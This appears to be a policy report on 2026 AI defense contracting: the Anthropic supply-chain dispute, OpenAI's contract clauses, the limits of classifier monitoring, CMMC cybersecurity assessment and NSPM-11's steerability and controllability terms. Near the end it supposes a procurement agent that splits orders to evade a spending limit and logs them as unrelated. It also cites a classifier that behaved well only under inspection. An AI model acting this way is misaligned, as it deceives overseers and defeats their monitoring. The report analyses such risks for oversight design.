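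The government's defenders can reply that any buyer may stop using a product it dislikes, and that agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience. The 25% cap also limits what the vendor would owe for removing the system, to at most $1 million on a $4 million order. But termination for cause is worse for the vendor than termination for convenience, because it goes on the vendor's record and can count against it in later competitions. GSA could remove much of the risk of abuse, while keeping its right to test, by publishing the scoring rule and the pass mark and keeping only the questions secret. A vendor accused of bias could then ask for its score, and an independent tester could repeat the measurement with new questions.

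## The 2026 Pentagon contract disputes over AI use limits

In the Pentagon's contract disputes of 2026, vendors wanted contracts to list things the military may not do with a model. Such limits would restrict the government's conduct, whereas GSA's clause governs how a vendor's model behaves. These limits also need checkable criteria, but because the buyer is the party that might breach them, the vendor needs evidence of how the model is used.

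### "Any lawful use" and the break with Anthropic

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for choosing models. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes an objection that 90 days was unrealistic for such a hard problem. The order on contract language was easier to carry out because "any lawful use" removes the vendor's limits, leaving only those in the law, and needs no benchmark.

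The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is the fullest public account. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told the company to drop all its restrictions for a new deployment and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

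Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. Testing Claude could in principle settle the question of reliability, but not the argument about surveillance.

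On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

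### Two courts and two procurement laws

The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California case concerned a power that Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

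Anthropic lost the second case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding of "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defense work despite the California ruling. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by mid-September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other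 models.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

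The courts differed more about how far a buyer may act on distrust than about the technology. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and that the government never explained why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The tests could miss one, since Slack and colleagues built a classifier that behaved well under inspection and badly on real cases. But that risk applies to every vendor's model, including those that replaced Claude.

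### What OpenAI's clause prohibits

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also reproduces what OpenAI calls the relevant contract language, which is narrower than these red lines.

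The clause in OpenAI's contract permits use "for all lawful purposes" but bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". To find a breach, an inspector would first have to find a rule that requires human control of the weapon in question. Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon's design allow appropriate human judgment, and the Pentagon has argued since 2018 that judgment and control are different things. A government lawyer could therefore say that the directive never requires human control and that the ban covers very little even under current policy. OpenAI could reply that courts try not to interpret a contract term in a way that leaves it with no effect.

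The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If a model ranks targets and an officer approves each one in ten seconds, the model is not directing a weapon independently, even if the officer gives each approval little thought.

### If the Pentagon rewrites the directive

OpenAI says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude that the published wording does not establish that meaning.

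They argue that a contract's reference to what is lawful ordinarily means the law in force at the time of performance. In 1871, a railroad settled an injury claim by giving a couple named Mottley free lifetime passes. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings institutions had agreed to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations, and the Court took this to include later ones. The only open question was whether the government owed damages for changing the rules.

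Drafters who want a contract to apply the law as it stood on a certain date can add a freezing clause, which appears mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI's excerpt doesn't contain one, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that such a clause would bind the US government, because courts presume that governments do not give up their power to legislate by contract.

Their reading of "lawful" is persuasive, but the doubt about freezing clauses applies less well to this dispute. The 1906 act made it illegal for the railroad to keep its promise, whereas the Pentagon could loosen its weapons policy and still lawfully keep a stricter promise to OpenAI. Any buyer can agree not to use a product in a way the law allows. If the contract stated a limit in full, that limit could still apply after the policy it came from changed.

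Suppose a revised directive allows a drone to choose its own targets within a set area and says no human control is necessary after launch.

| Term OpenAI has published | Tied to a date? | Effect of the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes" | No | None, if no statute prohibited such a drone before |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where policy "requires human control" | No | The ban no longer covers this drone |
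| Testing "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" | Yes | OpenAI can argue that the 2023 testing duty survives |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | No, but the contract partly spells it out | None |

The date doesn't serve OpenAI's purpose because the sentence containing it doesn't mention human control. At most, the date preserves a duty to test weapons in realistic conditions. Howard and Versweyveld think it doesn't preserve even that, because they read the sentence as describing the directive rather than making a promise. OpenAI's best answer is that the sentence contains the word "must".

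A contract that refers to changing rules can also become stricter. If Congress passed the Senate's draft section on human judgment, the law might require human control of more weapons, and OpenAI's ban would then cover them without a contract amendment. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without Congress. Crowell & Moring note that Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security also requires a yearly review of the directive, so the wording could change more than once during a contract. Nobody has to decide which reading of the clause is right until the overdue first revision appears.

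### The surveillance amendment and the other contracts

OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance on March 2 but did not change the sentence on weapons. The new terms prohibit intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. This is better drafting because it names a practice instead of referring to whatever the law forbids. US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

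The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the limits. An analyst might search purchased phone-location data for a foreign suspect and also retrieve records on thousands of Americans. The analyst would call that incidental, and an inspector couldn't prove otherwise even with the complete query log. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the wording on intent was "the get out of jail free card".

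OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the services, but the published contract language does not include this requirement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

The full contract is still not public. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI had no such section, but the government had not yet produced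 those companies' contracts for classified networks.

One document defined special OpenAI models for national security as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language, and the Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not the final version.

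A tester can count refusals, so "refuses no more than five of these 500 lawful requests" would be a checkable criterion, while "minimal" leaves the number open. A cap on refusals can also undo another contract term. Vendors enforce their use limits partly through the model's refusals, so a low enough cap would remove those limits without mentioning them.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Senator Warren wrote that Congress had received almost no details of the contracts. She asked for the full terms, and whether OpenAI's had changed between February 28 and May 1.

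### Who can see a breach

The disputes involved three ways of enforcing a limit on use. The vendor can write it into the contract, build it into the system, or rely on the buyer to follow its own rules.

| | Legal term | Technical restriction | Buyer's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's cloud-only deployment and filters | "Lawful operational use" |
| Who can see a breach on a classified network | Government users and contractors with access | The vendor's cleared staff, if they can see the logs | Government users, auditors and cleared legislators |
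| What can follow | The vendor ends the contract or sues | The system blocks the request | Discipline, or pressure from Congress |
| Main weakness | The vendor may never learn of the breach | A filter can't see the purpose of a request | The Pentagon writes the rule and judges its own compliance |

Anthropic's limits show how little a legal term can do without evidence of compliance. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. After the strike on the school in Minab, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part.

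Even asking how a model is used can create problems for a vendor. An Anthropic executive apparently asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael cited this as a sign of hostility, although the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. After an episode like this, a vendor will have fewer such conversations, even if they are its only way to learn of possible breaches.

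OpenAI says its technical restrictions let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers (programs that flag or block forbidden requests), and cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers work alongside the government's users. These controls are much stronger than a promise alone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only rule excludes. That argument holds for a drone that has lost its communications link, but the rule doesn't stop a model in a data center from compiling a target list that drones then attack without further review.

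Classifiers also have to find rare breaches among a great many ordinary requests. Warren cites a Pentagon statement that its staff had written tens of millions of AI prompts in five months. As an illustration, take 10 million prompts of which 100 break a limit, and a classifier that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

true alerts = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alerts = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

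Cleared staff would have to review about 10,090 alerts to find 90 breaches, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be a real breach. They also could not judge many of the alerts from the text alone. A request to match phone locations to addresses looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. Reviewers who did find a breach could not freely tell the public or colleagues who lack clearance. Whether reviewers have any access probably depends on terms like those in the blacked-out oversight section.

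Anthropic, which lost its place, had less technical control over its deployed models than OpenAI, which signed. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, whereas Anthropic could not change a model once it was deployed. The Pentagon would not accept a written limit from Anthropic that went beyond the law. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", so in principle its filters should block only what the contract already forbids.

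### Elected officials or vendors

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander could plan around having to make that call during a missile attack.

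Anthropic answered that it was describing what its product could safely do, not second-guessing military decisions. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is a good reply to the charge of a veto, because a buyer with other suppliers can switch. It is a weaker reply once a model is part of systems that take months to replace, as in the situation Thayer describes.

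Some critics of the Pentagon share its unease about vendors' influence over military decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies could make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Warren objects that requiring use to be "lawful" restricts too little, because no law prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons and Congress cannot see the contracts. The argument that elected officials should decide is strongest where legislators set limits and check that they are followed. Legislators have so far done neither for autonomous weapons, which leaves the choice to the department that wants to use them.

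Presidential policy has since moved further against vendor control. Trump's June memorandum requires that no vendor be able to disable a national security system in use, and Crowell & Moring report that agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. If "disable" means switching off the whole system, the policy may not affect OpenAI's filters, but if it includes blocking one kind of request during an operation, the policy conflicts with OpenAI's right to update those filters as it sees fit.

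A contract can limit how an AI system is used without relying on the vendor's ability to shut it off. It could spell out the prohibited use, require the system to log every request, and give a cleared auditor outside the chain of command the right to read the logs and report breaches to Congress, but not to interrupt an operation. The vendor would not need access to information about operations.

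## Enforcement: what contractor cybersecurity rules show

An auditor's right to read logs achieves little unless there are enough auditors to use it and suppliers are penalized for misreporting. Computer security has the longest record on both points. Since the 1980s, the Pentagon has tried to buy "trusted" computers and "adequate" security, terms no more precise than "explainable".

### Trusted computers

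In 1983 a Pentagon center run by the National Security Agency published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for trusted computer systems. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D (the lowest) to A1 (the highest). A C2 system had to identify each user, let owners control who could open their files, and keep an audit trail. An A1 system also needed a formal mathematical specification of its design. Government evaluators examined each product and listed those that passed, so a buyer could write "C2" into a contract instead of "trusted".

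A 1987 federal policy called for C2 protection on most shared government systems by 1992, but buyers and vendors gradually stopped using the rating scheme. An evaluation could take years and covered only one version in one configuration. Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in 1995, when Microsoft was already selling the next version, and the rating applied only to a machine with no network connection. Agencies kept buying newer, unrated products, so vendors had little reason to seek evaluation.

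The United States, Canada and four European countries first published its successor, the Common Criteria, in 1996. The vendor states the product's security functions, often following a profile written for that type of product, and a commercial laboratory paid by the vendor checks them at one of seven assurance levels. The level reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, so a product with modest claims can reach a high level. Windows 2000, for example, reached level 4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The United States later moved away from the general levels toward profiles with specific tests for each type of product, such as firewalls or phones. These are easier to check, but each covers much less than the word "trusted" implies.

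### From "adequate security" to a score

Much of the Pentagon's sensitive data is stored on its suppliers' networks, where rating individual products doesn't help much. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, therefore requires suppliers to provide "adequate security" for certain unclassified information, defined as protection "commensurate with the consequences and probability" of loss, misuse or unauthorized access. Two inspectors could disagree about what is commensurate, so the clause also sets a minimum: suppliers had until the end of 2017 to implement NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

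Most of the 110 requirements are much closer to checkable criteria than the clause's definition is. One requires users to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when they log in. Others are incomplete. "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts" contains no number, so a company that allowed 1,000 attempts could argue that it complied. A 2024 revision of the list has blanks for such numbers. In 2025 the Pentagon published the values it wanted in those blanks, but it still holds contractors to the older revision.

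The Pentagon's scoring method gives each unmet requirement a weight of 5, 3 or 1, according to how much damage the gap could do:

score = 110 − (sum of the weights of all unmet requirements)

The weights add up to 313, so scores run from −203 to 110. A supplier without a written security plan can't calculate a score. The method gives partial credit on only two requirements, multifactor authentication and encryption.

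The score is easy to recompute, but it doesn't show which protections are missing. A company scores 95 whether it fails three of the most heavily weighted requirements or fifteen of the least heavily weighted. The Pentagon began requiring these scores in late 2020, and most suppliers calculated their own.

### Audits and the move to outside assessment

Audits soon gave reasons to doubt what suppliers reported. A 2019 report by the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation. If the ten had been a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at least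 74% of such contractors were in violation (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024. CMMC changed who checks the existing security requirements but added almost no new ones.

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
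| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or, for defense-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110 plus 24 | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

At every level, the supplier must also affirm each year that it still complies. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected controls. A supplier with a few gaps can receive a conditional status but must close them within 180 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

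Phase I of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which relied on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025. Phase II would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it on July 13, 2026. The official announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), gives the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors as the main reasons.

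Assessors were in short supply. By December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead a team. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* reports that about 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification. If all of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each team leader would have to complete about 92 a year, or one every four days. The phased schedule would have spread out the initial demand, but GAO found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, and GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of the program.

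Someone must also check the assessors. Each assessment firm must pass a government assessment of its own network before it can assess others. But *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* (Shaw) describes a 2025 inspector general audit that found the Pentagon had not effectively carried out its procedures for confirming that firms were eligible. The supplier also chooses and pays its assessor, which gives lenient firms a commercial advantage unless someone reviews their work.

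Contractors must still protect data during the suspension because the contract clause and the NIST requirements still apply, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and selected government checks. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that more than half favored the pause and some degree of reform. By late October, the task force reviewing the program had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that, in a survey by Redspin, a company that sells assessments, most respondents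 already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it despite the pause.

### Cost and box-ticking

The cost estimates in this dispute cover different things. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration's estimate of up to $594,000 also includes new systems, staff and repairs. CSIS points out that much of that sum would pay for protections that suppliers should have had since 2017.

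Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, put the cost to business at more than $7 billion a year and the number of companies needing assessment at more than 100,000, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. At the Pentagon's estimate of $102,000 per company every three years, assessing 100,000 companies would cost about $3.4 billion a year. Unless assessments cost far more than that, half or more of the $7 billion must go to something else, probably meeting the underlying requirements. Dropping outside assessment would save that portion only if suppliers also left the requirements unmet.

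Small companies still have fair complaints. Prime contractors, which hold the main contract, often demand Level 2 from subcontractors that handle no sensitive information, in case they handle some later. A company without a defense contract may also have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can bid for one, while an established competitor can recover some of its costs through existing work.

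Davies also told a conference in September 2026 that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment describes one moment while threats keep changing. She added that CMMC does not address protecting the machines on a production line. This is a failure of content validity, since the 110 requirements protect data and a factory can meet all of them while its equipment remains easy to sabotage. Neither objection is a reason to prefer self-assessment, because a supplier's own score also describes one moment and is based on the same requirements.

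The evidence on whether security improved consists mostly of scores and opinions. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average self-assessed score was negative in every year of the survey before 2025, then rose to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. Even a score of 51 means a company admits failing at least 12 requirements, more than eight years after the deadline. In the survey, 77% said that complying with the rules meaningfully improves national security, but that figure doesn't measure how often attackers broke into their networks.

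Over the same year, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Some companies may have raised their scores without improving their security, since the score had begun to affect whether they could win contracts. But when surveyed in May, suppliers still expected outside assessments in November, which may have made them examine their own claims more critically. If so, the prospect of outside assessments was already improving self-assessment before the Pentagon withdrew them.

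### The price of a false score

A supplier that reports its own compliance still faces a legal risk if the report is false. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement to support one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that reports a cybersecurity score without checking it can be liable. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This gives employees, who often know the real state of a network, a strong reason to report false claims.

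The Justice Department announced three settlements in 2025 that show what counts as a false statement.

| Supplier | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP, a defense technology company | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, after a subpoena. |
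| Raytheon and Nightwing, which bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business | $8.4 million | Raytheon used an internal system that lacked required controls and a security plan for work on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, while a laboratory doing defense work had no antivirus software. |

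Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the Raytheon or Georgia Tech allegations were true. MORSECORP's reported score of 104 implied that it failed at most six of the 110 requirements, but a score of −142 means that it failed at least 51. The Pentagon could have discovered the discrepancy at any time by sending an assessor.

How well such penalties deter lying depends on the chance of being caught. If a company could save $594,000 by lying and expected to pay $4.6 million if caught, lying would be profitable on average whenever the chance of detection was below about 13%. Including legal fees and lost business would lower that threshold, but the example shows why whistleblowers and spot checks matter even when penalties are large.

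The government also has to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that labeling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make a false statement about it material. If an agency pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The budget office's instruction is to treat AI vendors' disclosures as material to payment, but if agencies routinely pay vendors they know have not supplied them, a court may conclude that the disclosures were not material.

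### Controls and judgments

These cases were possible because a cybersecurity score rests on facts an investigator can check, such as whether an employee needs a second proof of identity to log in. If 40 answers about such facts are wrong on a score sheet, the score is false, whatever anyone thinks of the company's security in general.

Judgments of quality are harder to prove false. In a 2019 case about hospice claims, a federal appeals court held that a doctor's opinion that a patient was terminally ill was not false just because another doctor reasonably disagreed. Other appeals courts have taken a different view, but an AI vendor that certified its model as "appropriately transparent" would have a similar defense. The government would need to show that the vendor didn't believe the statement or had no reasonable basis for it.

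Vagueness does not protect a vendor completely. In a 2023 case about pharmacies that had to report their "usual and customary" prices, the Supreme Court held that the pharmacies' actual beliefs were relevant even if the phrase was ambiguous. An internal email that called a model's explanations fake could therefore be powerful evidence. But a case that depends on finding such an email is slow and uncertain, and it gives honest vendors no guidance on how good their explanations must be.

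A measured result avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose the claims reader failed two runs of 299 trials and passed the third, and its supplier told the agency that it had run the test only once. That statement would be false, and the agency wouldn't need to argue about whether the software was "reliable". The contract would have to require the supplier to report every run and keep the raw results, because an investigator could not reconstruct what happened without those records.

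The same approach works for design features and records, but no list of yes-or-no controls can show how a system will behave in new conditions. A company that meets all 110 requirements can still lose data to a new kind of attack. This limit probably matters more for AI, because buyers usually care most about behavior, and a vendor can change a model many times before a three-year certificate expires.

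### Who would check AI criteria

CMMC ran short of assessors even though it had a settled list of requirements, years of preparation and a large pool of cybersecurity professionals to recruit from. There is no agreed list of AI criteria, and fewer people can design a planted-error test or tell whether an explanation is faithful than can check a password policy. A few AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but a program for thousands of government purchases would need many more evaluators.

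The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, provides an independent check on major weapons. The military services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans, evaluates the results and reports them to the defense secretary and Congress, so a service that wants a weapon does not make the final judgment on whether it works.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 government staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. Liang later reported a proposal to cut its budget by two-thirds in fiscal 2027. The office oversees more than 200 programs, or more than four per remaining staff member, and the Senate's draft defense bill would add duties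 for autonomous weapons.

Cutting the central office removes much of the independent review, because the remaining testers work for the services that want to field the weapons. There may well have been some duplication between the office's work and theirs.

In section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress ordered another team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses. The section requires a standard assessment framework by June 2027 and assessments of major AI systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress left the Pentagon to set the performance thresholds. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so the mandatory assessments could exclude a powerful tool used by 40 targeting analysts.

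Section 1513 of the same act comes closest to extending the cybersecurity rules to AI. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI systems that covers insider threats, data poisoning (the planting of corrupted training data) and tampering by adversaries. The framework must draw on NIST's security publications and build on existing programs, including CMMC. The Pentagon must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make the framework's practices binding on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

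Some of these practices would be easy to check. A contract could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, and an assessor could test this by asking one employee to try copying them alone. Protection against data poisoning is harder to check. An assessor can confirm that a vendor records where its training data came from and who changed it, but can't show from those records that none of the data is malicious, so a vendor could truthfully certify that it followed every required step and still deliver a compromised model.

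The act also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, because Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A progress report on section 1513 was due to Congress on June 16, 2026. Less than a month later, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments in CMMC, so any AI security rules built on that program would, for now, depend mainly on vendors' own reports.

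## Alignment properties already named in law and policy

A model can mislead its users or act without permission even when security rules have stopped outsiders from tampering with it. Preventing this is a matter of alignment, which means that a system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Few official texts use the word, but since 2025 governments have written parts of the property into memoranda, bills and laws, usually under the terms "steerability", "controllability" or "loss of control".

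### Steerable and controllable national security AI

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a stronger duty, to assure that systems in the field have these properties. A system designed to be controllable could meet the memorandum's wording without being controllable in practice, and Directive 3000.09 has the same gap.

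The memorandum defines all four words. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A run of 299 trials could test reliability once someone specified the requirement and the conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some the system was not built for. The definition doesn't set the level, so a supplier could argue that a system was robust even if its accuracy fell from 99% to 60%.

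Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Most of these words leave something for a contract to settle:

- "Ability" belongs to nobody in particular. A developer can retrain a model, while an agency can often change only its instructions, so the same model may be very steerable for one and barely steerable for the other.
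- "Internal behavior" could mean the computations inside the model, which an inspector can examine only with access to its weights. It could also mean conduct that comes from the model itself and not from a separate filter.
- "Pursue" requires the system to aim at the objectives, not to achieve them, and an aim is harder to observe than a result.
- "Given" doesn't identify who gives the objectives, which matters when the developer, the agency and the operator want different things.

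Steerability is the closest of the four to alignment, but it describes how well someone can direct a system, not whether the system behaves as intended when unsupervised. A model that an enemy could quickly retrain would also be highly steerable.

Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". If a military depot uses an AI agent to order spare parts, monitoring its operation means logging its orders and the steps behind them. Monitoring outcomes means checking whether the right parts arrived, perhaps weeks later. Corrective action could be canceling an order, rewriting the instructions or switching the agent off. The definition accepts any of these, so it is looser than the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which requires a way to switch the system off. "As needed" also doesn't specify who decides to act or how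 quickly. If the agent places 500 orders an hour and a supervisor reads the log once a day, up to 12,000 orders could go out before anyone intervenes.

The definition doesn't require the agent to be honest either. An agent might split one large order into several small ones to stay under a spending limit, then log them as unrelated purchases. The depot would have its log and its off switch, but the supervisor would see no reason to use the switch.

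The memorandum sets no thresholds for any of the four properties and leaves others to decide how to check them. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI to two White House officials for review. The methods were then to be published "where appropriate", so the agencies could meet the deadline without publishing anything. No such methods appear to be public as of early December. In October, the NSA (2026) did publish advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other agencies.

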